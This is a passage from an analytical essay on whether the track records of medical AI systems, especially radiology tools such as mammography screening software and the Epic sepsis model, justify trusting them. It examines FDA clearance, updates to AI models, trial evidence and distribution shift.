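When the FDA clears a device, it does more than judge that the device resembles an earlier one, the predicate. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes an FDA statement that the listed devices had passed "a focused review" of their overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use. So a nurse who trusts a cleared device is relying on someone who has seen data about it. But much of what the FDA has established is how the device compares with its predicate, and the value of that comparison depends on how good the predicate was and how similar the two devices are.

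A predicate may have its own predicate, and the chain can run back through several devices. Muehlematter and colleagues, cited by Alshahrani, found that many AI devices with 510(k) clearance trace back in this way to devices that did not use AI. An older device's good record of measuring tumours with fixed rules is little help in predicting where a neural network will go wrong, even if both have the same intended use. The case for trusting the network therefore rests almost entirely on the data its maker submitted.

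Other chains begin with an AI device that the FDA examined as something new. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created product categories in which the FDA later cleared a total of 181 devices, though some of those devices may not have used the original as their predicate.

Small differences could also add up over a chain of devices. Suppose each new detector misses two more cancers in every 100 than its predecessor, and each study comparing the two is too small to detect the difference. The fifth successor would miss ten more in every 100 than the original, although each device had seemed equivalent to the one before. New devices may just as well improve on their predecessors. Alshahrani counted authorisations, not patient outcomes, so we can't tell from his figures whether decline or improvement is more common. The FDA could detect such a decline by having makers compare new devices with the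 original as well as with their immediate predecessors.

### What a new version inherits

An updated system usually has the same name, maker and interface as the old one, so users may assume that it has the same record. The FDA's list has a separate entry for each version that went through its own submission. Alshahrani grouped entries that appeared to be the same product, which reduced the 1,614 authorisations to 1,195 devices. Some updates need no new submission because the maker described them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorised along with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

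Suppose the old version of a system was right in 970 of 1,000 cases, and the new version has been right in 18 of its first 20. One way to estimate the new version's accuracy is to add the two records together, but give each old case a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = (18 + 970w) ÷ (20 + 1,000w)

| How much the old record counts | w | Estimated accuracy of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 1 | 988 ÷ 1,020 = 97% |
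| One twentieth | 0.05 | 66.5 ÷ 70 = 95% |
| Not at all | 0 | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |

Two errors in 20 cases are not much evidence that the update made the system worse. A version that was still 97% accurate would make at least two errors in 20 cases about 12% of the time. Judging from the new cases alone, the updated version's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on w, which is a judgement about how similar the two versions are.

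If the developers changed only the colour of the buttons, w should be close to 1. If they retrained the network, w is much harder to estimate. Hatherley notes that even training a network on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. A doctor who works at two hospitals could get different diagnoses for identical patients on the same day if each hospital has updated its copy of the system with its own data.

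Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases in which experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. A doctor who gets a different answer after an update needs to know whether the update corrected a mistake or introduced one. If she can't find out, she may be tempted to assume that the new answer is better just because it is newer.

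Hatherley considers the objection that he is holding machines to a higher standard than people, since experts also change their advice, and doctors follow revised guidelines without always knowing the reasons for the revision. He replies that you can ask a colleague why she has changed her mind, that small changes to a model can alter its outputs drastically, and that one system may affect millions of decisions. The first reply assumes that the colleague knows why she changed her mind. She probably does if she read a new guideline, but if a bad case last year made her more cautious, she may not have noticed its influence.

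Developers can measure how far a new version preserves the old one's successes. Hatherley describes a compatibility score, which Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2019:

compatibility = cases both versions got right ÷ cases the old version got right

The update described earlier preserved 85 of the old version's 90 correct answers, so its score is 85 ÷ 90, or 94%. A high score means doctors can mostly go on trusting the system where they had learned to trust it. But an update with a higher score tends to improve overall accuracy less, because the developers have less freedom to change the model. Developers also can't calculate the score reliably without agreed right answers. Doctors have no universally accepted definition of sepsis, for example, and no single test for it.

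Hatherley also suggests that developers could issue a notice with each update describing changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. This would help a hospital decide how much to rely on the system's earlier record, though he doubts it would help a doctor much with a particular patient. A system that changes every other day would also produce too many notices to read. He thinks interpretable models may often be the best choice where the stakes are high, because users could see what had changed.

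A hospital that has kept the 1,000 old cases can run the new version on them and count the errors, which is better than guessing at w. A surgeon who changes her technique cannot repeat her last 1,000 operations in this way. The test would give the new version its own track record, as long as the developers had not used those cases to train the update. That record would cover only old patients, so the hospital would have to keep checking the new version on current ones.

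## What do the performance figures from radiology show?

About three quarters of the 1,400 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Researchers have tested these systems on hundreds of thousands of patients, sometimes in randomised trials. If a track record can justify trust without an explanation, as Hinton argues, radiology should be the easiest place to see it.

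### Scoring a cancer detector

Suppose 10,000 women have a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, and 60 of them have cancer. Researchers mostly use four measures to describe how well a detector does:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of women with cancer whom it flags.
- **Specificity:** the share of women without cancer whom it clears.
- **Positive predictive value:** the share of flagged women who have cancer.
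- **Area under the curve:** as with the classifier of faces, the chance that a random woman with cancer gets a higher score than a random woman without.

A detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would produce these results:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 497 | 551 |
| Cleared | 6 | 9,443 | 9,449 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Its positive predictive value is 54 ÷ 551, or about 10%, so about nine out of ten women it flags do not have cancer. As in the earlier example of a scan classifier, the figure is low because cancer is rare. A small improvement in specificity, to 98.5%, would reduce the false alarms from 497 to 149 and raise the predictive value to 27%.

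Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless here. The detector classifies 95% of the women correctly, but a rule that never flags anyone would classify 99.4% correctly and find no cancers.

The area under the curve has a different weakness. A detector usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it flags a scan. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The area covers every possible threshold, which is useful for comparing systems whose makers chose different ones. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) points out that screening programmes would never use many of those thresholds. Two systems with the same area can perform very differently at the threshold a hospital picks.

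Sensitivity is the hardest to measure, because a woman who isn't recalled for further tests doesn't get a biopsy. If the radiologists missed her cancer, they find out when she develops symptoms or has her next mammogram. An interval cancer is one found between screening rounds, after a clear result.

The sensitivity that researchers report depends on how long they follow patients after a scan. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), where the first radiologist to read each scan had a sensitivity of 44%. Pairs of radiologists in a Swedish trial had a sensitivity of 74%. The gap in skill is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because two readers catch more cancers than one and the British follow-up lasted 39 months, against about two years in Sweden.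 The longer follow-up counted more late cancers as misses, including some that nobody could have seen at the time of the scan.

### From old scans to randomised trials

The first results to attract wide attention compared a network with a few radiologists. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University reported that their network, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In 2020 McKinney and colleagues, in a study led by Google, reported a network that missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists who had originally read a set of British and American mammograms. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, since researchers have moved on to study designs much closer to clinical practice. The table lists the designs from weakest to strongest.

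| Design | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reader study | Give radiologists and the system the same selected scans | Nobody's care depends on the answers, and the mix of cases is often artificial |
| Retrospective study | Run the system on a programme's old scans | Nobody examined the women whom only the system would have recalled |
| Prospective study without randomisation | Use the system on current patients and compare them with others | The two groups may differ in other ways |
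| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients get AI-supported reading | The result covers one system in one setting |

The outcome measured matters as much as the study design. Finding more cancers is weaker evidence of a benefit than having fewer interval cancers, and fewer deaths would be stronger evidence than either.

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of systems reading mammograms by themselves, covering 1.2 million examinations. The average area under the curve was 0.89, but they calculated that the figure in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. At the bottom of that range, a system would give a healthy woman the higher score in more than a quarter of comparisons with a woman who has cancer. Neither the year of publication nor the use of artificially selected cases explained the spread. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system will match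 the average there, and Ciurescu and colleagues recommend that every programme test a system locally before using it.

The measured benefit of AI support for radiologists seems to depend on how a study is designed. In five studies without randomisation, AI-supported reading found 22% more cancers, with a plausible range of 8% to 37%. In three randomised or paired trials, it found 13% more, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. This is the pattern one would expect if the non-randomised studies had compared groups that differed in other ways. Denmark's national programme shows how attractive such figures can look. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection there rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

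Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies in a different way and found practically no difference between screening with AI and ordinary double reading in cancers detected or women recalled. AI would still be useful if it let radiologists do less work for the same result.

The NHS tests of Google's system show how performance on old scans can change when a system goes live. On 115,973 old mammograms, the system had a sensitivity of 54%, compared with the first radiologist's 44%, but it also raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers then connected it to 12 sites without letting it influence anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the system's threshold needed resetting.

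### What the Swedish trial measured

The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial built into Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the software was Transpara version 1.7.0. It gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

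*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The table's detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
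| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if this rate was no more than 20% above the rate for standard screening. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. For every 100,000 women screened, that range runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers to about 32 more.

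AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, therefore goes too far. Chance could easily explain a 12% difference in this trial, and a European expert panel rightly calls it nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The women in the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, and the counts are small enough that chance could explain these differences too. The trial does show that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers. That result is valuable for a country short of radiologists, and it is what the researchers set out to test.

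The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it is easy to misread. The researchers could count only the cancers that had come to light, so sensitivity was in effect:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 surfaced over the next two years, so screening caught 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, of the total. That total is about 8.0 per 1,000 with AI and 6.8 without. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, both groups should have started with roughly the same number of cancers. But AI-supported screening found 1.4 more per 1,000, while only 0.2 fewer surfaced over the next two years.

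Chance may explain some of the other 1.2. Most of the rest must be cancers that went undetected in the standard group for at least two years. Radiologists may find many of them at the next screening round, when treatment could be harder. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the AI group had more unnecessary diagnoses, known as overdiagnosis. Detecting either kind of cancer raises sensitivity by the same amount.

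The European panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that the trial's endpoints included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explained in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute because deaths take so long to evaluate.

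Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who did not work on the trial, listed its other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The researchers tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. They did not collect data on race or ethnicity.

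### Germany's larger but weaker study

PRAIM covered more than four times as many women as MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with an AI system called Vara MG for that scan. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used the viewer.

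The system tagged 57% of scans as "normal" because it scored them as very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" that showed an alert when a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the system scored it as highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

Letting radiologists choose which software to use seriously skewed the comparison. Some read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted. This put harder cases, including more of the cancers, in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis to give most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and how the system had tagged them.

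| | With AI, raw | Without AI, raw | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment more than doubled the advantage in detection, to 17.6%, and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment may well be right, since the raw comparison is plainly unfair, and the result held when the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round. They also tested a pretend intervention that should have had no effect, and estimated its effect at 0.8%. But the plausible range for that estimate was −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Vara, the company that makes the system.

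Overdiagnosis is a bigger worry here than in Sweden. About 60% of the extra cancers found (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become invasive. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have interval-cancer figures, and they say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how much the extra detection helps.

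### Finding more and reporting faster

Doctors also use AI to decide which chest X-rays to read first. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, March 2026) reported a randomised trial of this. The software examined 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff in England. On randomly chosen days, it moved the abnormal-looking ones up the radiologists' list.

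When AI prioritised abnormal chest X-rays, the median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan with or without prioritisation. The 558 people diagnosed with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for the diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without, which was not a significant difference. Woznitza attributed the waits to the steps after the report, such as telling the patient and finding a clinic slot, which more accurate software would not have shortened.

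The software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in about a quarter of those. For 53 of the lung cancers, the software had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report mentioned no abnormality. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 when both had judged the X-ray abnormal. AI could probably have caught some of these 53 cancers earlier, but the software also flagged X-rays of people without cancer, and a radiologist who followed every flag would have sent many of them for scans they didn't need.

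A smaller randomised trial, in people without symptoms who had chosen to have a low-dose chest CT as part of a health check, shows that a higher detection rate can mean little. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports that radiologists found nodules, small spots in the lung, in 53% of examinations with AI and 33% without. They also recommended more follow-up scans with AI. Nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up, so there is no sign yet that the extra nodules were worth finding.

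### When radiologists and AI systems disagree

Almost all of these records come from a radiologist and a system working together. This matters because radiologists often accept the system's output when it is wrong or reject it when it is right.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine too readily, by showing radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong, and with those the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply. Even experienced radiologists did much worse, according to Knowable Magazine. Warning people about the bias may not be enough, since Sánchez describes another trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI. Dratsch's experiment was a simulation with no real patients. Radiologists in a clinic might be more careful, but they might also be more tired.

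PRAIM may show the same thing. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans the system had tagged "normal". In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. Perhaps some radiologists looked less carefully at a scan that already had a reassuring tag. The cancer counts are tiny, though, and the radiologists chose which scans to read in which viewer, so the difference may mean nothing.

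Radiologists can also distrust a system that is right. The safety net in PRAIM showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them and found cancer in 204 women whose cases they would otherwise have missed at that screening. They rejected the other 1,156, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of these were for women with cancer.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* partly answers this question using NHS records of 50,000 women whose later health was known. The researchers replaced the second radiologist with an AI tool and had 22 readers settle the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The outcome was no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin. The arbitrators corrected many of the tool's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some real cancers, which doctors diagnosed later. They could not tell from the tool's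 track record whether a particular case was a false alarm or a cancer. The researchers think better explanations might have helped, but testing this would require experiments that vary the explanation.

An experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not, on average, make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence even though both came largely from the same image.

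The evidence on general-purpose language models supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it and it does not come from scans. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, which used written cases. Physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, and a high score on written cases is no evidence that a model can read a mammogram.

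Nina Kottler, a radiologist and executive at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, looks for automation bias by comparing how often a radiologist accepts an AI system's results with how often the system is right. She told Knowable Magazine that if a system is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 of every 100 results, someone should talk to that radiologist. About five of those 100 results would be wrong, so a radiologist who rejected only one would have accepted at least four errors.

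Doctors' own skills may also decline when they work with AI. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a camera. After AI had become routine, the rate at which doctors found growths in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If the loss of skill is real, doctors will also become worse at catching the system's mistakes.

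### Hinton's 2016 forecast

In 2016 Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years and advised people to stop training them. Ten years later the number of radiologists is still growing, and Knowable Magazine cites a projection of at least 26% more over the next three decades. Britain doesn't have enough radiologists, and following Hinton's advice would have made that shortage worse. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, says in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that patients face "long, anxious waits" for scan results. The college expects over 20% of breast radiology staff to retire by 2030.

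Hinton was closer to the truth about reading images. Google's system caught more cancers than the first NHS radiologist to read the images, and in a neighbouring field at least one system works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in which software checked retinal photographs of 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed for the FDA.

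In breast screening, the evidence for removing the radiologist is much weaker. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that Vara MG tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read and would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI. But this was a calculation, and leaving those scans unread would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, and Jessie Gommers said the results do not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI.

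In 2026 the NHS began inviting women to EDITH, a breast screening trial that will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial will randomly assign each woman to standard reading or to one of two AI-assisted groups. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that at least one human expert will still look at every image.

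Hinton seems to have mistaken a job for a single task. A radiologist in the German programme also has to decide whether to accept an alert, discuss doubtful scans with colleagues and examine the women they recall. A system that is better at spotting tumours speeds up some of that work but doesn't do it for them.

### What a hospital could claim

In Sweden, radiologists who used Transpara 1.7.0 to decide which mammograms needed a second reader did 44% fewer readings, and interval cancers did not rise by more than about 18%. These results give patients at another hospital a good reason to trust its use of AI for mammograms if its patients, machines and radiologists are much like the Swedish ones and it uses the same version in the same way.

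A hospital could not cite the Swedish trial as evidence that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do, because the trial never compared the two. Nor could it cite the trial as evidence that AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. If the hospital let the software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist, it would be using the product for a different job, and the trial's result would no longer apply. The hospital would have even less support for using a different company's detector, or a chest X-ray classifier that may have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

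Gommers and colleagues got their result without explaining any of the risk scores, which counts in Hinton's favour. But the radiologists also had the scan and the software's help in finding suspicious areas, and in PRAIM each alert came with the area marked. A mark tells the radiologist where to look so that she can judge the spot herself, though it doesn't give the system's reasons. Neither study measured how well radiologists would do with only a score.

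The hospital would also have trouble buying the version of the AI that the Swedish researchers tested. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021 and the final results came out in January 2026, by which time the maker may well have been selling a newer version. In Germany, Vara updated its AI models three times while PRAIM was still collecting data, so the study's figures are an average over several versions.

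## When does a good record fail to predict the next case?

Even if a hospital could buy the exact version of Transpara that the Swedish researchers tested, it would use it on women who were not in the trial. To rely on the trial record for its next patient, the hospital has to assume that the record is long enough, that the patient resembles the earlier ones, that the system was right for reasons that still apply, and that it works the same way when nobody is testing it. Any of these assumptions can be false, and collecting more cases of the same kind helps with only the first.

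### Too few cases

As with a user's own checks, a system that has handled 300 cases without a serious error could still make one in up to about 1% of cases. That rule of thumb comes from finding the highest error rate p that would still produce n clean cases 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who may read that an operation has had no complications or may not have had a disaster themselves yet.

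| Cases checked | Highest plausible error rate after no errors | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 63 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 630 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 |

A radiology department that reads 30,000 scans a year would need ten years to read 300,000, and the system's developers would probably have replaced it by then. Even the MASAI trial had only about 53,000 women in its AI group. A type of failure that never occurred in that group could still affect as many as 1 woman in 18,000.

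Comparing two systems takes a lot of cases too. Suppose 90% of patients recover when doctors follow one system's advice and 80% when they follow another's. With 50 patients each, we would expect 45 and 40 recoveries, but the plausible range for the difference would run from 4 percentage points in favour of the worse system to 24 in favour of the better one. About one time in ten, the worse system would do at least as well by luck. With 500 patients each, the range would narrow to 6 to 14 points in favour of the better system, and the worse one would almost never do as well. The same arithmetic applies to patients comparing two surgeons.

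People can also be too cautious. A system with 300 clean cases could have an error rate of 1%, but its rate is probably lower. Suppose a hospital's existing procedure fails in 0.5% of cases. If the hospital cautiously assumes 1% for the new system, it will keep the old procedure, even though the new system is probably safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire and recommends starting from everything already known about the error rate.

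Starting from a supposedly neutral assumption about the failure rate doesn't avoid the problem, because there are several to choose from. After 300 cases without a failure, two standard ones give estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%. If earlier versions of the product failed about once in 1,000 cases, that rate would be a more useful starting point than either assumption, provided the new version is similar.

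When a record is too short, the remedy is to collect more cases. Some errors are too rare to show up in any affordable trial, so hospitals have to keep counting errors after they start using the system. Inspecting the system can also help. An engineer who finds that a radiotherapy machine has a separate mechanism for cutting off the beam has a reason to expect few overdoses, even if the record covers few treatments.

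### Different cases

A long record can still mislead a hospital whose patients differ from the ones in the record. Researchers call such a difference between test cases and real ones distribution shift. Suppose a system is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. Its overall accuracy depends on r, the share of cases that are rare:

accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − r) + 0.60 × r

The system is right 91.5% of the time at a general hospital where a tenth of the cases are rare, but only 77.5% of the time at a specialist centre where half of them are. Another million cases from the general hospital would only make the 91.5% estimate more precise.

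The specialist centre could work out its own figure if the developers reported common and rare cases separately. But a study of 1,000 patients at the general hospital would include only about 100 rare cases, so the true figure for those could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. And if the centre treats a kind of patient that the study didn't include, it can't work out its own figure from the study's results.

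A model for predicting sepsis did far worse in some hospitals than its maker's figures suggested. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, based on studies at three sites.

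*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's area under the curve was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert for 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model caught just 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

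Differences between patients explain only part of this failure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used billing codes to define sepsis, a definition he considered imprecise and not meaningful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection, so a model can score well by predicting what the doctor already thinks.

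*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results at other hospitals ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could have read an honest report from the best site and learned almost nothing about how well its own copy would work.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. It did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version beat the old one everywhere, with areas of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were a fairly good guide this time. But the sites still differed a lot:

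| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Michigan also had the most patients whom the model could not help. Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

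The figures for the new version may slightly overstate its performance. Doctors could see the alerts, which might have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, so the effect was probably small. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version as of August 2025.

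The remedy is to establish the system's track record where the hospital will use it, then monitor it, because patients and working habits change. Inspecting the formula could have helped with the first version, which was a kind of weighted sum. A doctor could have noticed that antibiotic orders raised the score, but the model was proprietary.

### The wrong cue

A system can also get the right answers by using cues unrelated to the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet, Stanford's pneumonia detector, and trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Its area under the curve was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

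Even without the Indiana results, the model's scores contained a clue. It did better on the mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays than on either set alone, where it scored 0.805 and 0.733 respectively. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH ones. A model that can tell the two sets apart can therefore give every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score and usually be right. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays only by hospital system would score 0.861.

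They then trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both systems. Heat maps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. These maps showed what the network could use to recognise a hospital system, but they did not show what the pneumonia model had used.

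An experiment provided better evidence about the pneumonia model. The researchers assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two places, 5% of whom had pneumonia. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the places, and trained a new model on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | Area under the curve, same two places | Area under the curve, Indiana |
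|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more useful the hospital was as a cue, the better the model did at Mount Sinai and the NIH and the worse it did in Indiana. A buyer who saw only the Mount Sinai and NIH scores would have picked the model that did worst in Indiana of the three.

The score of a model trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays fell from 0.802 to 0.756 on the Indiana X-rays. That drop could have been chance, because the Indiana set contained just 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The same model's score fell clearly, to 0.717, on the NIH X-rays, so one external test with few sick patients is weak reassurance. The researchers discovered another cue only by looking at the images. Mount Sinai's emergency department used portable scanners from a different manufacturer than its wards did, and stored the images with black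 and white reversed. Pneumonia rates differed between the emergency department and the wards, and a network could tell their images apart every time.

Many developers of Covid-19 detectors created an even worse version of this problem by taking all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021). For one training set, they took 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any difference between the sources, such as lettering style, was then a perfect clue to who had Covid-19. They took a second set from a single region of Spain, expecting fewer such clues.

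Models trained on either set scored above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources, but when DeGrave and colleagues tested each model on the other set, it scored only 0.70 to 0.76, losing about half its advantage over guessing. The researchers noticed this drop before they looked for its cause, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

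Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that show which side is left. The researchers also trained a network to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive. The network made the lungs cloudier, as Covid-19 does, but it also changed the markers and borders. Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. In one case, giving a negative X-ray the marker from a positive one raised the model's estimated probability of Covid-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

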